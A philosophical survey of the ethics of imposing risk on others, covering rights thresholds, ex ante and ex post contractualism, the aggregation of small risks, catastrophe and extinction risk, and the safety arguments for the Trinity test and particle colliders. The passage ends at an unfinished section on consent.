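McCarthy's polluter can pollute either the pond he shares with a neighbour or a river with a million people downstream. He also has a perfectly safe option, but it costs more. McCarthy put the neighbour's risk at one in 100,000, while Smith uses one in a thousand. If we use Smith's figure and assume the risks downstream are independent, the two cheaper options compare as follows.

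| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk to any one person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of victims | 0.001 | 1 |
| Chance that anyone is harmed | 0.1% | 63.2% |

A limit on the risk to each person favours using the river. If the limit is one in 500,000, using the pond infringes the neighbour's right but using the river infringes nobody's, even though the expected number of victims is a thousand times higher with the river. A polluter who exceeds the limit can therefore meet it by spreading the risk over more people.

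McCarthy based the case on one of McKerlie's, in which the people at risk own farms. McKerlie says the farmers could transfer all the farms to one person or a corporation, whose rights would then forbid the dumping. He finds the dumping objectionable even if the farmers keep their farms, and he concludes that a theory based on rights cannot deal with risk satisfactorily.

McCarthy instead thinks that if it is wrong to impose a one-in-100,000 risk of death on one person for a certain benefit, it is also wrong to impose a one-in-a-million risk on each of a million people for the same benefit. The High-Risk Thesis cannot explain this, because it gives the people downstream no right against such small risks, so there are no infringements to add up. The Risk Thesis can, because it implies a million infringements in the river case and only one in the pond case.

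But the seriousness of each infringement matters as well as the number, and each one downstream is only a thousandth as serious as the neighbour's. If death counts as a million units, the neighbour bears a burden of 1,000 units and each person downstream bears one. The river is worse only if we add up the burdens of different people, which gives a downstream total of a million units. If we compare only the largest burden on any one person, the river is still better, even on the Risk Thesis. McCarthy admits that it is unclear how rights aggregate, and accepts only provisionally that they do.

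### Justifying a risk to each person

The best-known moral theory that rules out adding up burdens in this way is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it could be reasonably rejected by someone. People can object only on their own behalf, so nobody can reject a principle because of the total harm it does. A natural way to apply the test, described in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021), is to compare the strongest individual complaint against a principle with the strongest against each alternative.

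In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident. To save him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, upsetting millions of viewers. We should obviously save him, however many people are watching. Contractualists explain this by pointing out that the worker suffers all of his own pain, while nobody suffers the viewers' combined disappointment. Scanlon does let numbers break ties between equally serious harms, so we should save two people from death rather than one.

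Contractualists disagree about what complaint a person has when the outcome is uncertain. Ex ante contractualists, such as Aaron James, Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick, look at each person's prospects before the outcome is known. They discount a person's complaint against a harm by how unlikely that person is to suffer it. Ex post contractualists, such as Sophia Reibetanz and Michael Otsuka, look at how people will fare in the possible outcomes, and give full or nearly full weight to the complaint of whoever turns out to be the victim. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) reports that Scanlon originally reasoned ex post but changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015).

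The ex ante version favours using the river, because nobody downstream has a complaint more than a thousandth as strong as the neighbour's. It may even permit this when the polluter could pay for safe disposal instead. On the earlier scale, a one-in-a-million risk of death is about as great a burden as a bruise. If paying for safe disposal would burden the polluter more than a bruise would, the polluter has the strongest complaint. An ex ante contractualist can reply that Scanlon's test applies to general principles, and that people downstream would face a much greater risk if every polluter followed a principle that allowed this. That is a good reply where there are many polluters, but it doesn't help if there is only one.

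The ex post version also leaves the people downstream with only their tiny individual complaints, though less obviously. Steuwer reports that Reibetanz would let us anticipate an unknown victim's complaint only if it is certain that there will be a victim, and there is a 36.8 per cent chance that the river harms nobody.

Steuwer objects that certainty cannot be so important. Suppose a coin toss will harm A and benefit B if it lands heads, and do the reverse if it lands tails. One of them is certain to be harmed, unless the coin lands on its edge. It would be odd if that remote possibility changed what we may do. Steuwer therefore suggests that ex post contractualists should consider "the worst-off person", whoever that turns out to be, and discount this person's complaint by the chance that nobody is harmed. The worst-off person downstream then has 63.2 per cent of a full complaint, compared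 with 0.1 per cent for the neighbour, so the river is a much worse option.

This version seems to forbid ordinary activities such as flying. Planes sometimes crash and kill people on the ground, and each victim loses much more than any one traveller would lose by giving up flying. If the victim's complaint counts almost in full, it outweighs each traveller's. Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that Scanlon's theory, interpreted ex post, is extremely demanding.

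### Three vaccines

Frick's main case for the ex ante version concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Vaccine 3 is certain to protect 999,000 children completely and certain to fail for the other thousand, whose names we know. The table uses Rüger's illustrative values, on which a life in full health is worth 10, one with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0.

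| Vaccine | Expected value for each child | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 million |
| 2 | 9.99 | 9.99 million |
| 3 | 0 for a thousand known children, 10 for the rest | 9.99 million |

Someone who simply adds up benefits will rank Vaccines 2 and 3 equally and prefer either of them to Vaccine 1. The ex ante contractualist ranks Vaccine 2 first, and ranks Vaccine 3 last because each of the thousand known children has an undiscounted complaint against being left to die. The ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1 because about a thousand children will die if we use Vaccine 2, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have.

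Frick thinks this last verdict is wrong. To support the ex ante view, he considers a single child, Ann. If we cared only about Ann, we would give her Vaccine 2, which has a higher expected value for her than Vaccine 1. The same is true of every other child. We can therefore treat the mass vaccination as a million separate gambles, one for each child and each in that child's interests. Whatever happens, we can tell each child, or the child's parents, that we did what was best for that child on the evidence we had.

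Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, finds this kind of argument persuasive but not decisive. The vaccine will turn out not to have been in the interests of the children who die, and someone might think that people's actual interests matter more than what seemed to be in their interests beforehand. But nobody could have acted on the outcome before it was known, and a parent who insisted on Vaccine 1 at that point would have been making a mistake.

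The argument helps much less in the river case. Each child takes a risk for their own benefit, whereas the people downstream get nothing from the dumping. Frick's argument shows that the interests of the people who bear a risk can justify it, but it gives no reason to think that a risk becomes easier to justify when we move it from one unwilling person to a million others.

### Gambles made in stages

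If a gamble is justified whenever it is in everyone's interests beforehand, some horrible policies seem justified. James Lenman imagines a government that holds a lottery, gives the winners a benefit and has the police kill the losers. If there are enough winners and very few losers, the lottery improves everyone's prospects.

Frick's answer is the decomposition test. We divide a plan into the acts that carry it out, and ask whether each act can be justified to everyone affected, given what people know when it is performed. Drawing the lots passes this test. But when the police come for a loser, they know who she is, and killing her is certain to be bad for her. Her good prospects before the draw no longer justify killing her, so the plan fails at this second stage.

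Vaccine 2 passes the test because nobody has to do anything further to the children for whom it fails. But if doctors found a cure for those children a week later, they could not justify withholding it by saying that the children had already had a fair gamble.

The ex ante test does not rule out the killings if the government replaces the police with a machine. In another of Lenman's cases, quoted in Dougherty (2013), *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, someone presses a button, and a machine draws the lots and kills the losers. Pressing the button is the only act, and it takes place while everyone's prospects are still good. It is hard to believe that automating the killing makes it permissible. Lenman's explanation is that a purpose can justify endangering people only if it is compatible with taking reasonable precautions for their safety. A driver can check the brakes, but precautions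 against the machine's killing the losers would defeat the plan. This restriction is plausible, but it does not follow from the ex ante test and has to be added to it.

### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is a particular person known to be in danger, while a statistical victim is an unknown member of a group in which we can predict deaths. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation, but few will be moved by a report that worse hospitals will cause a slight rise in preventable deaths. The ex ante view gives this preference some support, since the girl has a much stronger complaint than any one of the many patients.

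Rüger argues that the ex ante view makes far too much depend on what we happen to know. Suppose we have tested all the children and found that Vaccine 3 will fail for exactly a thousand of them, but a computer fault has destroyed the names. Each child now has a 99.9 per cent chance of being protected, just as with Vaccine 2. The ex ante view therefore permits us to use Vaccine 3, but would forbid it if we still had the names, even though the same children would die whether or not we knew who they were.

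In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box, which is made of ordinary glass, and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, which will slightly but permanently disfigure the people in them. You have to choose which, and if you refuse, he will kill everyone. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her life. But suppose the boxes are opaque and any hostage could be in the weak one. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should now let him shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside.

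This result depends on how many people are in the strong boxes. The ex ante view would require you to save the person in the weak box if there are fewer than 20, and to sacrifice that person if there are more. Yet adding hostages doesn't make anybody's disfigurement worse. Frick calls this reasoning counting the numbers without aggregating, but Rüger thinks it is exactly the trade-off between people that contractualists set out to avoid.

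Steuwer responds by discounting complaints only for objective chance, not for ignorance. In one of Otsuka's cases, the government can avert a disaster in two ways. With the first, a man in Florida, Bob Johnson, will lose his leg. The second will release dust over forty million Californians and kill the one who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but that person is certain to die if the government releases the dust. Steuwer gives this Californian a full complaint, which outweighs Bob's. The same reasoning applies to whoever is in the weak glass box and to the children whose names the computer lost.

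If a truly random roulette wheel will select the Californian, nobody is doomed when the government decides, so Steuwer holds that it may spare Bob's leg. Otsuka thinks the government should still sacrifice the leg. Steuwer's view also requires that objective chances exist, which Rüger doubts. If earlier events already determine which children Vaccine 2 will fail to protect, those children are doomed in the same way as the Californian with the gene. Steuwer's view would then agree with the ex post view about Vaccine 2, unless there can be objective chances in a deterministic world, as some philosophers believe.

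Ex ante contractualists face a further problem when people's interests conflict from the start. In Frick's example, a miner is trapped and will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. For the same money, we could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of a hundred other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would save two lives on average. Frick would save the trapped miner, whose complaint is much stronger than anyone else's. An ex post contractualist can agree. Rüger calculates that the chance of saving at least two of the others is only about 60 per cent, so saving two lives on average is not equivalent to preventing two certain deaths.

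With a thousand other miners, we could expect to save twenty lives, and even Frick thinks that at some number like this we should let the trapped miner die. Francis gives a harder case for the ex ante view. A random lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or Ted, an identified Californian. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante view seems to favour Ted. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, defends ex ante contractualism as a good account of many conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, but concedes that it may be impossible to reconcile with all our intuitions.

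Frick replies that contractualism is only part of morality, and that the loss of many more lives can outweigh a stronger individual complaint. Following Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Francis answers that we cannot simply add up everyone's wellbeing, because then enough headaches would outweigh a death. Frick therefore needs a rule that adds up deaths but not headaches. If he finds one, we could use it to decide all these cases without contractualism.

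Francis's own proposal builds on partial aggregation, the view that many serious harms can together outweigh a somewhat worse harm to one person, but that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a death. He argues that even a small risk of death must count as relevant when it competes with a certain death. The New Yorkers' eight million small claims then add up to 800 expected deaths, against Ted's one. In the river case, a million relevant claims add up to one expected death, against a thousandth of an expected death in the pond. The proposal gives the intuitively correct answer in both cases, but it has to add up different people's claims to do so, which Scanlon's theory was meant to avoid.

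### Is contractualism just cost-benefit analysis?

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists cannot avoid aggregation. She concludes that many of their principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest work only in a few peculiar cases. Those remaining principles would forbid all ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk. Contractualists also cannot set risk aside as a special topic, because the harm from virtually all harmful conduct is uncertain when the agent acts. Even someone who fires a gun at a person's head is not quite certain to hurt them, since the gun might misfire.

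The first part of this charge is correct when everyone has the same prospects. The expected total is then the number of people multiplied by what each can expect, so whatever is best for each person ex ante also produces the highest expected total. This is why the ex ante view and cost-benefit analysis agree about Vaccine 2 and the opaque boxes. The second part applies to the ex post view, which has difficulty permitting aviation.

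But the ex ante view sometimes departs from cost-benefit analysis. It rejects Vaccine 3, which has the same expected total as Vaccine 2, and it prefers the river to the pond, although the river has a thousand times as many expected victims. Its verdict on the river is hard to accept. It is also unclear how far Frick's argument extends to everyday activities. Frick divides the vaccine cases into individual gambles with equal risks, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* deals with routine activities that we cannot divide in this way. For these, some contractualists turn to compensation.

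### From small gambles to a certain death

Most people think we should save one person from death rather than cure any number of headaches. Smith notes that Thomson called this obviously true. But most people are also willing to drive to the pharmacy for a headache, although they might die on the way. Several philosophers have argued that these two attitudes are inconsistent.

Alastair Norcross gave an early version of this argument in 1998. He argued that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since those risks would lead to five deaths on average, with a less than 1 per cent chance of none. He also argued that five million people each running that risk is better than each having a moderate headache for a day, as the example of driving to the pharmacy shows. He concluded that one person dying is better than five million people having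 headaches. The argument assumes that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Many opponents of utilitarianism will reject this assumption, and some, including Thomson, have doubted that outcomes can be simply better or worse.

Dougherty therefore gives an argument that is only about what people may do. Someone has swallowed poison and will get a headache and then die. You can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one will certainly save the person's life but won't help the headache. The chancy one will cure the headache as well, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. In a slightly condensed form, the argument is as follows:

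1. You may give one person the chancy antidote.
2. If you may give it to one person, you may give it to each person in a series, however long.
3. If the series is long enough, it is nearly certain that about one person in every billion will die and that the others will be cured of their headaches.
4. So you may make that result nearly certain.
5. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is wrong to make it nearly certain.
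6. So you may let one person die in order to cure the headaches of 999,999,999 others.

A utilitarian will accept the conclusion. Anyone else has to reject a premise, and (3) is just mathematics.

Rejecting (1) would mean never exposing anyone to any risk of death for a small benefit. Dougherty points out that we would have to stop giving friends lifts to the airport, serving them sushi and kissing them.

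Derek Parfit would probably have rejected (2), since he thought we may usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we take it very many times. Tenenbaum could reject it too, because he holds that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible. Dougherty replies that each dose affects only one person, and that whether you may give it depends on what it might do to that person. He contrasts this with a case in which the risks build up. A small lifeboat has a one-in-100-million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and the chance doubles with each additional child. If children may face a risk of up to one in 30 million to spare them a long and tiring journey in a safer boat, two may board but a third may not. In the poison case, treating one patient makes no difference to the next. Dougherty's defence of (2) therefore seems stronger here than it would be for the Sunday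 driver, whose trips all endanger Jones.

An ex ante contractualist can accept (1) to (4) and reject (5). The chancy antidote improves the prospects of everyone who gets it, including those who die, whereas an identified person whom we abandon to cure other people's headaches never had anything to gain. This seems to be the best reply, but Dougherty has a counterexample. A billion people have swallowed the poison, and a random wheel will distribute the antidote. You can make a billion doses that save lives but leave the headaches, or one dose fewer of a kind that also cures the headaches. The second option improves everybody's prospects but guarantees that somebody dies. Dougherty thinks choosing it is clearly wrong. Steuwer may be less sure, having accepted letting a random wheel kill a Californian to save Bob's leg.

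Smith's idea is that we may ignore harms that would be sufficiently abnormal. The reply this supports depends on how the antidote fails. If it fails by pure chance, the failure is not abnormal and we are not permitted to ignore it, so (1) is false. If it fails only through some extraordinary accident, we may ignore that possibility in each case and in the whole series. Then (5) is false, because a death somewhere in the series can be nearly certain and still abnormal.

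Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, makes a similar argument against partial aggregation. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* sets it out in three cases, where a "zillion" is some enormous number. In the first, you may cure one person's headache even if doing so has a one-in-a-zillion chance of killing somebody else. In the second, you may not cure a zillion headaches if doing so is certain to kill one random person out of another zillion. In the third, you walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives another person one of the zillion tickets in a lottery whose winner will be killed. Pressing any one button seems like the first case, but pressing all of them has the same result as the second.

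In Horton's argument, unlike Dougherty's, the people at risk are not the people with headaches, so we cannot say that the gamble is good for those who bear it. An ex ante contractualist would have to deny that the second case is wrong, because each person at risk has only a one-in-a-zillion chance of dying, which gives them a weaker complaint than a headache would.

Wu shows that the problem for partial aggregation doesn't depend on risk. Suppose you should save 20 arms rather than one life, and 20 fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers. On Monday you can save two lives or 40 arms, on Tuesday 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, and on Wednesday 3,200 fingers or one life. Each option would help different people. If you follow these priorities each day, you save 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and one life. The options you turned down would have saved twice as many of each.

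Wu concludes that partial aggregationists must choose between two ways of making decisions over time. If they judge each choice by the people it affects, they may press every button, but they must deny that doing so is equivalent to a single act that cures all the headaches and causes one death. If they judge whole plans, they must deny that pressing a button in the corridor is equivalent to curing one headache on its own.

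Horton objects to both approaches. If you judge each choice separately, the rule leads you over the week to the worse result, which it would forbid you to choose all at once on Monday. If you judge whole plans, what you should do on Monday may depend on whether your weak heart will let you live until Wednesday, although that makes no difference to anyone you could save on Monday. Wu replies that Horton's objection to each approach relies on the other, so a partial aggregationist can consistently choose either one. This answers the charge of contradiction, but the partial aggregationist must still accept the odd result of the chosen approach.

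## Does it matter if everyone would be harmed at once?

In Dougherty's antidote case, many small risks make it nearly certain that a few people will die, but most will not. If the risks were instead fully correlated, either everyone would die or nobody would. Two acts could each give all eight billion people a one-in-a-million risk of death in these different ways. The scattered act imposes an independent risk on each person, while the all-or-nothing act risks a single event that would kill everyone.

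| | Scattered act | All-or-nothing act |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely result | About 8,000 deaths | No deaths |
| Chance that at least one person dies | Practically 100% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 0.0001% |

Many people would think the all-or-nothing act much worse, because it might end human history. Surprisingly few theories of risk agree with them.

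### Why some theories prefer the catastrophe

Someone who counts only expected deaths will be indifferent between the two acts. So will an ex ante contractualist, because each person's prospects are the same under both. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that any method that looks only at each individual's expected wellbeing has this result. Rights against risk do not distinguish the acts either. With a threshold of one in 500,000, neither act infringes anyone's right, and on the Risk Thesis each act infringes eight billion equally small claims.

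Ex post contractualists may even prefer the all-or-nothing act. On Steuwer's version, the worst-off person has an almost full complaint against the scattered act, but only a millionth of one against the all-or-nothing act, because that act will almost certainly harm nobody. A limit on the chance of killing anyone at all would have a similar effect, forbidding the scattered act and permitting the all-or-nothing one.

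Egalitarians have another reason to prefer it, since nobody ends up worse off than anybody else if they all die. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes to score each possible outcome by the level of wellbeing that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then to take the expected score. If φ is a function that gives extra weight to the worse off, the score for n people with wellbeing u₁ to uₙ is:

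score = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n)

For example, let φ be the square root, and let life count as 1 and death as 0. If one of two people dies, the score is (½)², or 0.25. If a coin toss decides whether both live or both die, the expected score is 0.5, so the shared gamble is better. Of our two acts, the scattered one lowers the expected score by about two millionths and the all-or-nothing one by one millionth. Fleurbaey's reason is that a population whose members all share the same fate is like one person taking a gamble, and an evaluator should not be more cautious than that person would be.

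In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) give an argument that supports the same ranking. A stranger can treat two children who are going blind with one of two medicines. The first will leave both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The second will give one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get perfect sight. The second medicine is better for each child in expectation (0.825). But suppose the stranger would choose the first if she knew which child would end up severely impaired under the second. Then she knows she would choose the first whichever child that was, so she should choose it now.

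Suppose both acts give everyone a small benefit, worth slightly more to each person than avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death. If we had full information about the scattered act, we would almost certainly know that about 8,000 particular people would die for other people's small benefits, and we might well refuse. With full information about the all-or-nothing act, we would almost certainly learn that it would be harmless and go ahead. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that their argument does not apply when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, so it gives us a reason to reject the scattered act but not the all-or-nothing act.

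These arguments concern how deaths are distributed among people, and in an extinction everyone dies, so the deaths are distributed equally. If the all-or-nothing act is worse, it must be for some other reason.

### Sharing risk and avoiding catastrophe

In the classic work on this conflict, *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that aversion to catastrophe conflicts with a preference for sharing risks equally. On Keeney's definition, which Stefánsson explains in *Catastrophic Risk*, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, because the expected number of deaths is the same but more people might die.

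Suppose that either Ann will certainly die, or Ann and Bob will each face an independent 50 per cent risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Sharing the risk seems fairer, but it creates a 25 per cent chance that both die. If one death has badness B₁ and two have badness B₂, the expected badness of sharing is B₁/2 + B₂/4, which is less than B₁ only if B₂ is less than twice B₁. So anyone who prefers sharing, and judges only by the number of deaths, must think two deaths less than twice as bad as one, whereas someone averse to catastrophe thinks them more than twice as bad.

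Keeney's theorem is less damaging to catastrophe aversion than it looks. Someone can value a fair distribution of risk for its own sake and also care about how many people die. Rheinberger and Treich also note that the theorem assumes independent risks. Both of our acts expose everyone to the same risk, so fairness gives us no reason to prefer either.

A shared fate can still have advantages. Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and who know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. He thought they should fly together, because each has the same chance of survival either way and flying together almost eliminates the chance that some will be left to grieve for the others. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Stefánsson gives a similar example in which Ann and Bob are the only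 doctors in a remote village.

Surveys give little support to catastrophe aversion. When researchers asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground, only 20 per cent thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents worse. Most of the surveys Rheinberger and Treich review had similar results. But they mostly involve fewer than a thousand deaths, and answers can change with the wording, so they are weak evidence of what people think about extinction.

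### What extinction adds

After the scattered act, nearly eight billion survivors could help and compensate the victims' families, but human extinction would leave nobody to give or receive help or compensation.

Survivors of the scattered act could also learn from the deaths. Suppose the true risk is ten times what the experts estimated. The scattered act will then kill about 80,000 people instead of 8,000, and if the deaths come gradually, people can notice the error and stop. With the all-or-nothing act, there is a 99.999 per cent chance that nothing happens and the error goes unnoticed, and otherwise everyone dies and nobody is left to correct it.

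The largest difference is the loss of future generations. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, makes a rough calculation. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a hundred years, and humanity lasts another billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 billion lives, compared with 8,000 from the scattered act. Even if a future life counted one ten-thousandth as much as a present one, the expected loss would equal ten million present lives.

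Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people only because they worry about later generations. He sets this worry aside by assuming that the population in his model already includes everyone relevant. But that population is fixed, whereas extinction determines whether future people exist.

Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss if extinction prevents future people from existing. A person who never exists has no complaint against us, so theories based on individual claims or complaints have trouble accounting for this loss. One could respond that the wrongness of imposing a risk does not depend only on complaints. This seems more plausible than concluding that extinction is no worse than the sum of the deaths it involves.

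### The Trinity test

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos had to consider an all-or-nothing risk: that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, argues from well-established physics that it would not. As Kent describes the report, it concludes that it is unreasonable to expect a chain of fusion reactions between nitrogen nuclei, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere is even less likely. The report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way and recommends further work, but it gives no numerical estimate of the risk.

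The figure "three in a million" comes from an interview that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, published in American Weekly on 8 March 1959. According to both Kent and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would go ahead only if the risk was less than three in a million. Kent adds that the calculated figure was reportedly slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

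Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The figure may show how much risk Compton thought acceptable, since Kent knows of no attempt by him to correct the published account, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the test was. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

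### The colliders

Half a century later, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York raised a similar question. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek, while trying to calm fears about black holes, mentioned strangelets. These hypothetical clumps of matter might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until they consumed the Earth. Wilczek thought such a disaster "not plausible", but his remark alarmed the press.

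A safety report followed on 28 September 1999. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the proposed disasters. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

Kent's criticism concerns the second argument, which only gives an upper bound on the risk. In their first version, the reviewers put the bound for ten years of operation at about one in 10,000 on the most cautious assumptions, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised them, they withdrew the reassurance and lowered the bound to one in 100,000. With six billion people alive, that still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, derived a bound of one in 50 million, or 120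 expected deaths, and described it as "safe and stringent". The group's leader called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent replies that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also compares the collider with British policy on nuclear waste, which limits the risk of accidents that might kill about five people to less than one in a million per year. An equally strict limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future lives count fully.

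The comparison with 120 certain deaths assumes that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. Egalitarians like Fleurbaey can deny this when everyone shares the same fate, but they would still have to explain why the loss of future generations would not more than offset the difference. Kent also stresses that a bound on the risk is not an estimate of it, and that the true risk may well have been zero. He shows that the bounds alone did not justify running the collider, but he does not show that it was dangerous.

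Some people at CERN and Brookhaven suggested an "asteroid test": an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Kent answers that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 unwilling people a year by pointing out how many people die anyway. This seems right, since it isn't permissible to add to a danger just because it already exists naturally.

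### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a further problem with very small risk estimates. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives us the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the probability we need is:

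P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Together these put the overall risk at about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the reported risk. Experts do make such mistakes. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model.

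The argument behind CERN's bound for RHIC had about thirty steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far greater than the risk the argument was meant to exclude. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning. They pointed out that anyone able to examine the Earth's record will find that the Earth has survived, even if most planets like it have not.

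However, correcting Tegmark and Bostrom's bound lowered it from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to less than 10⁻¹² per year. A flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion, so the result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

The debate about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN focused on black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable. The published analysis by Steven Giddings and Mangano is more persuasive because it uses three arguments, each of which covers a possible failure of the one before:

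1. Several physical theories imply that any black holes would quickly decay.
2. Stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays should already have produced dangerous ones.
3. Even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this approach but do not think it settles the matter. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the whole safety case is seriously flawed. The chance of disaster if it is flawed must then be below 0.15 per cent, and they ask for an argument that it is. A physicist could reasonably reply that a mistake in a safety case is not evidence that black holes will destroy the Earth. But if we apply the same limit to Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, the chance of disaster given a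 flaw must be below one in ten billion. That would be very hard to establish for any experiment that could conceivably cause extinction.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

If tiny probabilities of extinction count, it may seem that they could forbid anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection, known as "Pascal's mugging": someone can always claim that a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh its improbability. (The paper thinks the objection irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.)

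Ord and colleagues have a good reply for some cases. We know of no way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two possibilities cancel out. But this reply does not work for strangelets, because running a collider might produce them and leaving it idle would not.

A more general proposal is to ignore any risk below some cutoff. Regulators call such a risk *de minimis*. This saves time, but it fails when people take many such risks. Stefánsson gives the example of a regulator who approves many chemicals because each one's risk is below the cutoff, although together they are dangerous. The RHIC reviewers assumed about 200 billion collisions over ten years. If we ignored any risk below one in a trillion per collision, we could accept an 18 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

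Martin Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. This at least avoids inconsistency, because abnormality does not build up over a series. But it would also mean ignoring the 18 per cent chance of disaster, as long as the disaster would need enough special explanation.

The best fix is to apply the cutoff to the total risk from the foreseeable series, as with the Sunday drives. If the limit for RHIC's ten-year run of 200 billion collisions is one in a trillion, the average risk per collision can be at most 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

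But this repair gives up much of what made the cutoff attractive, because regulators can no longer dismiss a risk just for being tiny. They have to add it to the others first, and Ord and colleagues' argument suggests that they can rarely be confident that a total is below one in a trillion. They also have to decide which risks to add together. If they count only one collider's run, a second laboratory starts again from zero. If they count everything humanity does, the total is already far above any such cutoff, so they can't ignore any risk, however small.

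## What is owed to people who never agreed to the risk?

Even if a regulator adds up the risks of a new factory correctly and finds the total acceptable, the people next door can object that nobody asked them. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson holds that anyone who needs to infringe a person's claim should first ask that person for a release, if there is time, and should afterwards compensate them for the losses the infringement causes. Thomson doubts that every imposed risk infringes a claim. But asking beforehand and compensating afterwards are the obvious things to do for people one endangers, and both become much harder when there are millions of them.

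### What consent can do

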